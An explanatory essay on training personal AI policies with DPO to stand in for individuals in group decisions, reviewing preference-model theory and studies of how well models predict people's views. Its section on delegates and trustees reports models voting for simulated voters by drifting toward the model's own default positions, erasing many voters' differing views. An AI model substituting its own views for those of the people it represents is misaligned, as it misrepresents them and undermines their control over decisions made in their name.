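Some preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, however large the network is. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how poorly a set of preferences fits.

Let $f(A,B)$ be the log-odds that a person prefers A to B. If the log-odds are differences between scores, they cancel around any triangle of texts. What remains when they don't cancel is the curl:

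$$\text{curl} = f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A)$$

| Preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | Curl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the Bradley-Terry model | 80% | 80% | 94% | 0 |
| Same order, but A beats C no more often than it beats B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Notices only large differences | 50% | 50% | 80% | −1.39 |
| Cycle | 80% | 80% | 20% | 4.16 |

The model can represent indifference between two texts by giving them equal scores, but this fails in cases like the third row. Someone might not care whether a wealth tax is 1% or 1.5%, or whether it is 1.5% or 2%, but still prefer 1% to 2%. No set of scores can reproduce all three judgements, because the first two would require all three rates to have the same score.

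DPO does best on the cycle by giving all three texts the same score and predicting 50% for every pair. Its loss is then 0.69, while a model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.50. More data or a larger network would not close that gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the choice of loss matters when some preferences form a cycle. In their invented example, three options form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. With β at 0.1, IPO chose the fourth option. DPO chose an option that usually lost to two of the others, because it beat the remaining one 99% of the time and log-odds give much more weight to near-certain wins.

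Wills and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a trained policy's loss can be from the best possible. The limit is a sum of separate terms:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; \text{capacity term} + \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24} + \text{sampling terms}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the average squared curl over random triples of texts. A larger network can make the capacity term arbitrarily small, and more pairs shrink the sampling terms, but neither affects $\mathcal{I}$. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, by contrast, the preferences have zero curl and the whole error comes from the small policy.

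The formula also shows how little the theory can guarantee for one person. One of the sampling terms is

$$2M \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}, \qquad M = \log\big(1 + e^{2B}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, and the guarantee holds with probability $1-\alpha$. With $B$ at 1 and 95% confidence, twelve pairs give a term of 1.7, although simply guessing has a loss of only 0.69. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 3,300 pairs. The limit describes the worst case, so a policy trained on twelve pairs may do much better than it suggests. But the theory also excludes preferences that are completely certain, and a stated opinion supplies only labels that look certain.

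### Which errors matter with a dozen pairs

The lack of restraint from β is probably the most serious error for one person's policy, because it affects every pair with only one label. Likelihood displacement is nearly as serious. In Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments, which are unusual in training on a single pair, the preferred answer always lost at least 0.21 of its probability. Poor ranking of unfamiliar texts also matters, because those are the texts the policy has to judge.

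Limited capacity matters less unless the developer stores each person as a very short vector. Curl is hard to detect. The wealth-tax writer's two pairs do not complete a triangle of comparisons. Even with all three comparisons, one answer to each can reveal a cycle but none of the milder departures in the table. Wills and colleagues leave estimating curl from data to future work.

Some of the repairs also assume a large dataset. Keeping the best 5% of a dozen pairs would leave less than one pair. Holding out four pairs for testing is not much use either, because a policy that guessed at random would rank all four correctly one time in sixteen.

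Other checks need no further answers from the person. The developer can compare the preferred texts' probabilities with their reference values, and test the policy on paraphrases and on statements from both sides of the opinion. For the wealth-tax writer, the developer would check that A still ranks above both B and C in several wordings.

Prompted policies such as Blair and Larson's avoid likelihood displacement and runaway margins because they are not trained on the person's pairs. A developer with only a dozen pairs would need evidence that DPO predicts the person's judgements better than a prompt does before accepting these risks.

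## How accurately models predict a person's views

A personal policy is useful only if it can predict how the person would judge texts they have not seen. Researchers have tested models on similar tasks using written opinions, past political choices, long interviews and hundreds of survey answers. Most only prompted a model, while a few fine-tuned one on people's answers. Researchers have rarely used DPO, so most of the evidence applies to it only indirectly.

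### What counts as a good score

A fair test needs held-out items, which are questions or statements that the person has judged but the model has not seen. Even then, accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because many questions have an answer that most people give. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested models on 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from people in 12 countries. GPT-4o, prompted with a short description of each person, predicted 52.8% of the answers exactly. Always choosing each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%.

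A model should predict a person's views more accurately than a rule that ignores the person, and more accurately than a rule that uses only their party or demographic details. If a model given someone's opinion on a wealth tax does no better than one given only their age and how they vote, the opinion has not improved its predictions.

The self-consistency baseline shows how much room there is above those rules. People do not always repeat their own answers, so researchers often report

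$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{model's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with their own earlier answers}}$$

Twin-2K-500 is a panel of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) reports that panel members repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. A prompted model matched their answers about 72% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.88 (72% divided by 82%).

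Normalised accuracy is a model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. A score near 1 can be less impressive than it sounds, because guessing scores above zero and 1 isn't the maximum. If people repeat their answers to yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, a coin toss scores 0.63. Someone who gives their usual answer 92% of the time will give the same answer twice only 85% of the time, because they may depart from it on either occasion. A model that always predicted their usual answer would be right 92% of the time and score 1.08.

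A model can also score well on accuracy without telling people apart. If most people rate a wealth tax 4 or 5 out of 7, a model that answers 4.5 for everyone is usually close, but its answers don't show who likes the tax more. Correlating the model's answers with the real ones across people exposes this failure.

### Predicting from a written opinion

Blair and Larson ran the experiment closest to a stated opinion about a wealth tax, using prompted policies. Their data came from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements about it from 1 to 5. The researchers put one person's opinion in a prompt, asked Llama 3.1 8B to paraphrase it, and measured how probable each of the five statements would be as the paraphrase. They compared the statements' ranking by length-averaged score with their ranking by the person's ratings, then repeated the test with only the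 last 75%, 50% or 25% of the words in each opinion.

The rank correlation between scores and ratings rose as the model received more of the opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as still somewhat low with the full text. The rise is good evidence that the model was using the opinions, since the statements were equally fluent in every condition. It doesn't show that a longer opinion is always better, because shortening a text from the front can remove the sentence that states the writer's position. The full text may have done best just because it was the only version that always contained that sentence.

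A useful control would be to score each person's statements with a stranger's opinion in the prompt. If the correlation barely fell, the model would mostly be favouring statements that everyone likes. With only five statements per person, random scores typically give one person a correlation about 0.5 above or below zero, so only the average over all 42 people means much.

The weak result may be due as much to the scoring as to the opinions. Blair and Larson did not subtract a reference policy's log-probability, so their scores reflected fluency as well as agreement. Asking for a paraphrase also lowers the scores of statements that the person would agree with but did not think to mention. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe's embedding model ordered about four in five pairs correctly in one abortion survey, which suggests that written opinions contain more information than these scores captured. A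 DPO policy scored by its implicit reward might capture more of it, but Blair and Larson's experiment can't show that.

### Predicting from political choices

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website asked volunteers to choose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an attempt to predict the 8,719 choices that 267 people made among 67 policies. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each example gave a participant's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, followed by two policies and the one they had chosen.

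Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters correctly predicted 76.7% of the choices made by the other half of the participants. GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon were each right about 70% of the time. The models beat a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. This rule assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's policies and one from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The rule makes no prediction when both policies come from the same candidate, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time in those cases.

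Party is therefore a poor substitute for a person's views on individual policies. But the models had no information about the test participants' own choices, so two people with the same demographic details got the same predictions. Much of the models' success could come from learning that some policies, such as curbing tax evasion, are popular with almost everyone. A harder baseline to beat would have been always choosing the policy that won more often in the training data. The models also sometimes changed their prediction when the two policies swapped places, and some models gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

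These were pooled policies trained with supervised fine-tuning. Nobody in the study tried DPO, although the data would suit it well because each choice is already a preference pair.

#### One trained model for each person

*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* comes closer to testing a personal policy, since it trains a separate model for each of 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. The prompt names only the country, so all other information about the person has to come from training. Each candidate's model was trained on 48 answers to policy questions and each voter's on 67, with 12 more held out for testing. The German party models had larger training sets and were tested on a different questionnaire.

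The researchers compared several ways of using the answers. Supervised fine-tuning taught a model to write an argument and then the person's answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its answer matched the person's. They also tried ORPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference policy, and prompting a model with the person's past answers without further training. The table gives macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Macro-F1 averages a model's performance over the possible answers, so a model that always gives the most common answer scores badly.

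| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Person's most common answer | 37.4 | 27.4 | 23.0 |
| Prompting with past answers | 56.0 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| ORPO | 43.5 | 43.3 | 34.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |

Training clearly beat prompting here, which is encouraging for the idea of a trained personal policy. For ordinary voters, though, the gain over guessing was modest, even with 67 answers from each voter. A larger model, with 24 billion parameters, scored only 45.4 on the voters. This is partly because the American and German questions allowed a neutral answer, which was especially hard for the models to predict.

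ORPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning in every case, and with the 24-billion-parameter model it fell below random guessing on all three datasets. These results are not a fair test of DPO, because the researchers did not tune ORPO's settings and DPO's reference policy, which ORPO lacks, might have prevented some of the loss in accuracy. The settings came from Stammbach and colleagues' work on Swiss parties, which had not tuned them either. Still, this is the closest available evidence, and it gives no reason to expect preference training to predict one person's answers better than supervised fine-tuning.

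The models were also more accurate for Swiss candidates on the left than for those in the centre or on the right. To test whether Llama's own political leanings caused this, the researchers reversed every candidate's answers and trained new models. If those leanings were the whole explanation, the reversed right-wing candidates should have become about as easy to predict as the original left-wing ones. They became easier to predict, but not by that much, so right-wing profiles may also be harder to learn for some other reason.

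### Interviews and long survey histories

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, producing transcripts that averaged about 6,500 words. With a person's transcript in its prompt, a model predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey with a normalised accuracy of 0.83, where 1 means matching the person's own consistency. Demographic details alone gave 0.74, so the interviews closed about a third of the gap between demographics and that consistency. Adding survey answers to the interview raised the figure to 0.86. Predictions from the interviews were less accurate for behaviour in economic games, with a normalised accuracy of 0.66.

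These are good results for prompted policies, and they suggest that how people talk about their lives contains information about their views that their demographics don't. But a two-hour interview produces far more text than most people will write before a group decision, and it covers many subjects rather than the single subject of a stated opinion.

Long survey histories have produced weaker evidence. Peng and colleagues tested models on 164 outcomes from new studies with the Twin-2K-500 panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann report those results alongside their own experiment with a German household panel, in which they gave three open models up to 766 of a person's survey answers and tested the models on 183 other questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel and had models predict people's later answers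 from those they gave before 2023. All three studies used prompting. The table shows how much each layer of personal information added.

| Panel | No personal information | Demographics | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (Peng and colleagues) | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| German, using Qwen 3 | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Dutch, using GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |

The American and German figures include partial credit for near misses, while the Dutch figures count only exact matches, so figures are comparable only within a row. In the American study, adding hundreds of a person's answers to their demographics barely improved the predictions. The correlation between predicted and real answers across people was only 0.20.

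The German correlations were much higher, at 0.50 for the same Qwen 3 set-up and 0.59 for the best one. But the German questions were mostly about people's circumstances, such as jobs, housing and migration, and the answers often follow from other facts in the record. Only 3.8% of the test questions, or about seven, concerned attitudes, values and personality, so the experiment is a weak guide to how well a model would predict someone's opinion of a wealth tax.

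Accuracy also depends on how a developer presents a person's record. In the German study, the raw questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary for every model at full length. The Dutch study improved its predictions by searching each person's past answers for those most closely related to the question. Deng and colleagues used an automated system to work out which answers mattered for predicting whether members of the Twin-2K-500 panel would buy 20 products at a stated price. Given a person's full survey history, GPT-5.4-nano predicted 57.3% of decisions correctly. Given answers to seven survey questions, on spending restraint and a taste for unusual brands, and rules for using them, it predicted 62.3% correctly. When asked again, people gave the same answer 85.0% of the time.

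A few relevant answers therefore predicted a person's views better than hundreds of mixed ones, which is mildly encouraging for modelling people from their stated opinions. A paragraph about a wealth tax is short, but all of it is relevant to the statements that a personal policy would have to judge. None of these panel studies tested paragraphs like this as input.

### Matching a population or a person

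A model can reproduce a population's opinions well while being wrong about many of its members. Suppose a model has identical information about 100 people, 60 of whom support a moderate wealth tax and 40 of whom oppose it. If it predicts that everyone supports the tax, it is right about 60 people but makes the group look unanimous. If it assigns support to 60 people at random and opposition to the rest, it gets the totals exactly right but is right about only 52 people on average. Without more information about individuals, the model can match the totals better only by predicting individuals less accurately.

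In the Dutch study, personal histories reduced the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers by 42%, but raised exact matches by only about five percentage points. Jia and colleagues also grouped respondents with similar answers into clusters, once using real answers and once using predicted ones, and the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common. Accuracy was highest for people with common patterns of answers and lowest for people with rare ones, who are the most likely to need a policy of their own.

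In Brazil, the fine-tuned models were most useful for estimating how popular each policy was in the full sample. The choices of a random 5% of participants accounted for about 30% of the variation in popularity between policies, and adding a model's predictions for other participants raised this to about 75%. The simulated users in PRISM-X were also much better at ranking chatbots by their average popularity than at finding one participant's favourite.

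Good averages can also mislead. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace people with models in behavioural research. In one large comparison, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that experiments had found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement on some questions can't rule out systematic errors on others. They recommend collecting some human answers and using them to correct the model's averages. This can correct an estimate of how many people support a wealth tax, but it can't identify whose views the model got wrong.

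### Too uniform and too polarised

Models tend to make the members of a party too similar and the parties too different. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured this in three American surveys. They prompted models with each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. The table shows the results for a survey on climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 means the same as in people.

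| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The most capable model had the largest distortions, although it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. Bang and colleagues point out that most people form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged follow a party line closely, but the models treated everyone as highly engaged.

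For the wealth-tax writer, this matters most on questions the written opinion doesn't settle, such as the choice between the heaviest tax and no tax. A policy whose prompt also included the writer's left-wing politics might choose the heaviest tax because it fits the party stereotype. A model labelling preference pairs for DPO could do the same.

Higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes all weakened the excessive correlations between issues, but Qwen's simulated people then answered too randomly. When asked the same questions twice, they were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people over ten days. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person a fixed level of political interest, a set of values, and particular issues on which they disagreed with their party. With consistency kept close to the human level, this method reproduced the correlations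 between issues better than every alternative in all six combinations of model and survey.

The remedy works for a simulated population because it generates these traits at random. It would be useless for a real person, since a random departure from the party line is unlikely to match that person's own. A personal policy requires information about where the individual differs from the party line, which a stated opinion can supply.

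#### Base and post-trained models

Some of the exaggeration comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A "base model" usually means one that has only learned to predict ordinary text. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with post-trained versions, which had also learned to follow instructions and give answers people like. They asked each model 59 survey questions on the economy, had it reply in its own words as a member of a given group, such as Republicans or Protestants, and sorted the replies into the survey's answer options.

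The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Base models also reproduced each group's distribution of answers more accurately. Post-trained models were generally better when asked to state directly what percentage of a group would give each answer.

Blair and Larson's prompted policies were post-trained models. A base model might be a better DPO reference policy for modelling opinions, though it would follow instructions less well. However, the experiment tested groups with no written opinions, so a base model's advantage might shrink or disappear once it has read what someone thinks.

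### What happened when a study used DPO

Ziaei's experiment provides the clearest evidence on DPO itself, although it trained pooled policies. Each prompt described a person in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad values. The training data came from 100,000 answers to 15 survey questions. The DPO pairs followed an earlier method, contrasting people with different demographics who had answered the same question differently. The test used six questions that were not in the training data. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the predicted answers within a country divided by that of the real answers, so 1 is ideal.

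| Policy or rule | Exact accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, before survey training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before survey training | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after DPO on survey answers | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Each question's most common answer | 52.6% | 0 |
| Each country's most common answer | 63.2% | 0 |

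DPO made both models considerably more accurate, including on questions they had not trained on. For Qwen, DPO was no more accurate than supervised fine-tuning and lost more of the spread in answers. Even the best policy did worse than predicting that everyone would give their country's most common answer, though that rule had the advantage of using the test answers to identify the most common one.

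Some results were far from the average. The larger DPO policy kept 70% to 87% of the spread in people's real answers in five Western countries, but only 11% in Nigeria. It predicted that all 1,544 people would say a man is "never" justified in beating his wife, although the real answers in Kenya averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never.

A good predictor should lose some spread, because when a description doesn't settle a person's answer, the best single guess is the same for everyone who fits the description. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor with these descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread on average. Most of the Western results are well above that, but those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are below it, so for those countries the policy failed to use differences that the descriptions contained.

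DPO's loss may explain why the policy became so uniform. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a description prefer one of two answers, and the reference policy considers the answers equally likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy towards probabilities of 60% and 40%. With β at 0.1, DPO trains it towards log-odds ten times as large, which gives the more popular answer a probability of 98%. Random sampling from such a policy would seldom produce the less popular answer. In Ziaei's experiment, random sampling changed only 3.7% of the larger policy's predictions and left the spread almost unchanged.

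*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, supports this explanation. Four models trained on three surveys came within 10% of the human level of diversity after about 3,000 examples. With fewer examples, one model became much less diverse than before training, so supervised fine-tuning may be risky for someone who has supplied only a dozen answers. Shi and Haupt tried using DPO to reduce excessive uniformity. In their study, cited by Bang and colleagues, simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions, and DPO only partly corrected this.

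Failing to reproduce the spread of a population's opinions matters less for Blair and Larson's proposal, because it models only one person. The equivalent error for an individual is treating a slight preference as nearly certain.

The evidence so far suggests that models predict individuals' views somewhat better than demographics do, but usually much worse than people predict their own. No one has yet directly tested DPO policies trained on written opinions. To do so, researchers would ask people to write an opinion, rate a set of statements, and rate them again two weeks later. They would then compare each person's DPO policy with the same model prompted with the opinion, the same model prompted with only the person's party, and another participant's policy. Blair and Larson's 42 people and five statements would be too few. They yield at most 420 pairs, so an accuracy of 70% would have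 a margin of error of more than four percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

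## What it means for a policy to represent a person

Accurate prediction is not enough to make something a person's representative, and it isn't always necessary. Someone who has been married for forty years may know exactly how their spouse would vote on a wealth tax, but they can't cast the spouse's ballot without permission. An elected politician can vote against the wishes of most constituents and still represent them. These cases are a problem for the fourth step of the argument for personal policies, which is that a policy that predicts someone's judgements may stand in for them in a group decision.

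Saying that a policy represents a person could mean that it captures what they would write, what they would agree with, or what they would accept as a group's decision, and these can differ.

### Writing, agreeing and accepting

A language model's probabilities most naturally measure what someone would write. Blair and Larson use these probabilities as scores, so a statement counts as good for the wealth-tax writer if the writer's policy is likely to produce it. Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine's reward model as predicting whether someone with a given opinion would like a given statement, which is closer to measuring agreement.

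Acceptance also depends on what the other members want, what happens if the group agrees on nothing, and whether the procedure seemed fair. The wealth-tax writer might think a proposed tax is slightly too heavy and still accept it as a compromise. They might also reject a moderate tax if the organisers had excluded its opponents from the discussion.

DPO could in principle model what a person would write, agree with or accept, because "preferred" means whatever the labels recorded. DITTO's pairs record what the person wrote. Asking "Which of these do you agree with more?" would produce pairs about agreement, and asking "Which would you rather the group adopted?" would produce pairs about acceptance. A written opinion is direct evidence only of what its author would write, so a developer who wants to model agreement or acceptance has to ask the person or guess.

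The differences show up in hard cases:

| Case | Example | Would write it? | Would agree? | Would accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed but never written | Parliament should review the rate every five years | Very unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Not mentioned in the opinion | Family farms should be exempt | Unlikely | Unknown | Perhaps, if others care about it |
| Weakly held | The rate should be 1%, not 1.1% | Possibly | Yes | Yes, but would accept 1.1% too |
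| Changed by an argument | A heavier tax is fine, because few rich people would leave | Only after hearing the argument | Only after hearing the argument | More readily after hearing it |

In the first case, raw log-likelihood is misleading because the writer would never have thought of a five-year review. The implicit reward may do better because it corrects for how unlikely the text was under the reference model, but only if the training pairs recorded the writer's agreement.

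The farm exemption shows a different weakness. A policy gives every text a probability, so it produces a score even when the person has expressed no view. As a safeguard, agents on the *Habermolt* platform join a debate unprompted only if the underlying model judges that their notes about the user are sufficient. Low and colleagues nevertheless found one debate in which 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had posted unprompted began with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had substantial notes. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. A model's judgement that it has enough information about someone is evidently not very reliable.

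Any method based on the Bradley-Terry model has trouble representing weakly held views, because the model infers the strength of a preference from how consistent it is. If someone picks a 1% tax over a 1.1% tax in 95% of comparisons, the model puts the rewards about 3 apart. It would put the same gap between a moderate tax and no tax if the person chose between them equally consistently, though they may care far more about having a tax than about a tenth of a percentage point. Comparisons that force a trade-off would help. For instance, a developer could ask whether the person would accept 1.1% in exchange for a farm exemption, which a one-sentence opinion doesn't reveal.

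### Clones and representatives

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) formally define what a stand-in has to get right. They treat a group decision as a series of steps. At each step, each participant sees the current situation $x$ and sends a message $u$. A procedure $\tau$, such as an AI mediator, turns the messages into the next situation. The last situation is the outcome $\omega$.

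A digital clone has to match the person's behaviour exactly:

$$\tilde\pi(u \mid x) = \pi^*(u \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } u$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ is the model's. A clone of the wealth-tax writer would make the writer's spelling mistakes as often as the writer does.

A digital representative only has to lead the procedure to outcomes of equal value. If $f(\pi, \tau)$ is the distribution of outcomes that results from behaviour $\pi$ under procedure $\tau$, and $g$ gives each participant's payoff from an outcome, the requirement is

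$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\big[g(\omega)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\big[g(\omega)\big]$$

for every procedure and payoff function under consideration.

Every clone is a representative, since identical messages lead to identical outcomes, but a representative need not be a clone, because messages contain details that don't affect the outcome. Suppose the group's draft proposes a heavy wealth tax. The writer might object that "the rich will just leave", while the model writes "Please keep the rate low enough that wealthy people stay." If the mediator responds to both by lowering the rate, the model has represented the writer in different words. Jarrett and colleagues prove the general point with a policy that keeps the content of a person's messages but always uses the same style. This policy is a representative but not a clone, as long as style never affects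 the payoffs.

They also argue that cloning can be too weak a standard in practice. A model that gets 95% of messages right looks like a good clone, but it has only about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right, and an early mistake can change the situations that follow. Judging the final outcome accounts for both effects.

The definition depends heavily on which procedures and payoffs it covers. If a procedure copied members' exact words into the final statement, style would matter. If a procedure ignored a member completely, any policy would represent that member perfectly. Suppose a mediator disregards the one person in a group who opposes all wealth taxes. A policy that always writes "I agree" leads to the same outcome as that person would, so it meets the definition under that procedure. It would no longer do so if the definition also covered procedures that respond to dissenters.

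The payoff function $g$ determines which of the three senses the definition captures. If $g$ measures how much someone agrees with the final statement, the definition captures agreement. For it to capture acceptance, $g$ would have to include what the person thinks of the compromise and of how the group reached it.

### An experiment with stand-in critics

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine project. The data covered 2,290 people in the UK and 1,662 episodes. In each episode, a group of three to five people discussed one question. Each member wrote an opinion, a mediator model with 70 billion parameters drafted a consensus statement, and each member wrote a critique of it. The model then revised the draft.

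The researchers used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO to train two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. They trained the models on critiques by 1,828 of the participants and kept the other 462 people and their questions for testing. Each model served everyone, so its only information about a particular person came from the prompt. The most useful prompt contained the person's opinion on the current question plus their opinions and critiques on other questions. Replacing the opinions and critiques on other questions with demographic details made predictions of what people wrote much worse.

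One real participant held almost the same view as the invented wealth-tax writer. Their critique supported a tax but warned that the wealthy would leave if it was too severe. The stand-ins produced these responses:

| Model | Critique written for this participant |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | Questioned the government's reasons for the tax |
| 1 billion, fine-tuned | Agreed with the statement and praised its nuance |
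| 30 billion, no fine-tuning | Doubted that there should be such a tax at all |
| 30 billion, fine-tuned | Agreed, but warned that too severe a tax would drive people away |

Only the larger fine-tuned model kept both halves of the opinion. The smaller one dropped the condition about people leaving, which a mediator would need when revising a draft that proposed too heavy a tax.

The researchers next gave the mediator these critiques in place of the real ones and compared the revised statements. A separate model estimated how much each replaced participant would agree with the revised statement. Estimated agreement fell significantly when the critiques came from models that had not been fine-tuned. It fell little or not at all when they came from the fine-tuned models, whether the researchers replaced one member's critique or the whole group's.

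This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The mediator's draft already reflected the participants' real opinions, so the stand-ins only had to handle the final stage. When the researchers replaced a single critique, an AI judge found little difference between the resulting statements, regardless of how good the stand-in was. Jarrett and colleagues attributed this to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying critiques. The differences between models were clearer when the researchers replaced everyone's critique, and the 30-billion-parameter fine-tuned model did best. The payoff results are also averages, so they could hide losses for some people.

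The biggest gap is that no participant saw the new statements. The payoff model came from the same line of research as the mediator, and the two may share weaknesses. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative and call for future work to include it. They present their models as tools for simulating group decisions, so that designers can improve a procedure before trying it on people, and not as substitutes for people in real group decisions.

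A developer could easily set up a DPO version by using each of the person's real critiques as the preferred text and another member's critique of the same draft as the rejected text. This would still train the model to write like the person. To train for outcomes directly, the developer could mark as preferred whichever critique led to the statement the person liked more, but this might teach the policy to exaggerate the person's views to gain influence.

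### Following instructions or using judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the classic dispute over whether representatives should act as delegates, who follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, or as trustees, who follow their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, defended the trustee's role.

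A personal policy can act as a pure delegate only where the person has left instructions. The wealth-tax writer left none about family farms, or about whether the heaviest tax is better than no tax. If the policy answers these questions anyway, its answers come from something other than the writer's stated opinion, so in practice it becomes a kind of trustee whenever that opinion doesn't cover the question.

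Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, examined what happens when researchers ask for a trustee on purpose. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and prompted four models to vote for them on policy questions. As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the voter in the short and the long term, and a formula combined the two:

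$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while "no" scores 60 and 50. With α at 0.8, "no" wins 58 to 46. With α at 0.2, "yes" wins 64 to 52. The researchers also tried a version that scored six five-year periods and gave less weight to later ones.

They compared the votes with each model's default position, meaning the answer it gave with no voter in the prompt. The trustee figures below put most weight on the long term.

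| Votes that matched the model's default | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Contested issues, Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Contested issues, GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Contested issues, Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Contested issues, Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Issues with expert agreement, Republican voters | 68% | 87% |

On contested issues, the trustees moved towards the model's default view, and Republican voters lost most of what made their votes different. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, because the trustees usually moved towards the expert view. But every model's default matched the expert view on those questions, so drift towards the default would explain both results.

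The experiment used old models and fictional voters, so nobody could ask the voters whether a trustee had served them well. It still shows why trusteeship is harder to defend for a policy than for a politician. Voters choose a politician partly for their judgement, but someone who writes a paragraph about a wealth tax has not chosen the political leanings of whichever model the organisers use.

### Changing one's mind

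In the Habermas Machine experiments, groups were less divided at the end than at the beginning. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that some participants changed their beliefs. If so, a policy built from the opinions participants wrote at the start would have represented views that some of them no longer held by the end.

A policy with fixed weights can still respond to arguments, because its probabilities depend on all the text so far. The common objection that a fixed policy can't be persuaded is therefore wrong if taken literally. Given evidence that few rich people left after a similar tax elsewhere, the wealth-tax writer's policy may well start to favour a heavier tax. In Jarrett and colleagues' framework, a perfect clone would change its position exactly when the person would.

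Real policies may not do this correctly. Some people would accept the evidence about the rich leaving, while others would distrust it or discover that they had a different reason for wanting a moderate tax. It is hard to tell from the original opinion which kind of person wrote it. Testing this would mean recording people's views before and after they hear an argument, and checking whether the policy's answers changed for the same people. Jarrett and colleagues' data are close to what this test needs, since the critiques respond to a draft, but the experiment did not measure changes of mind.

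A deeper objection applies even if the prediction is perfect. If the policy is given the argument and the writer isn't, the group's decision reflects the writer's hypothetical new opinion while the writer still holds the old one. Low and colleagues point out that in *Habermolt* most of the potential for changing minds lies with the agents, although many theorists value deliberation because it changes the people who take part. A speaker in a transcript on SayIt compares delegating deliberation to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The speaker wrongly describes the Habermas Machine as building digital twins of its users, but the comparison suits personal policies rather well.

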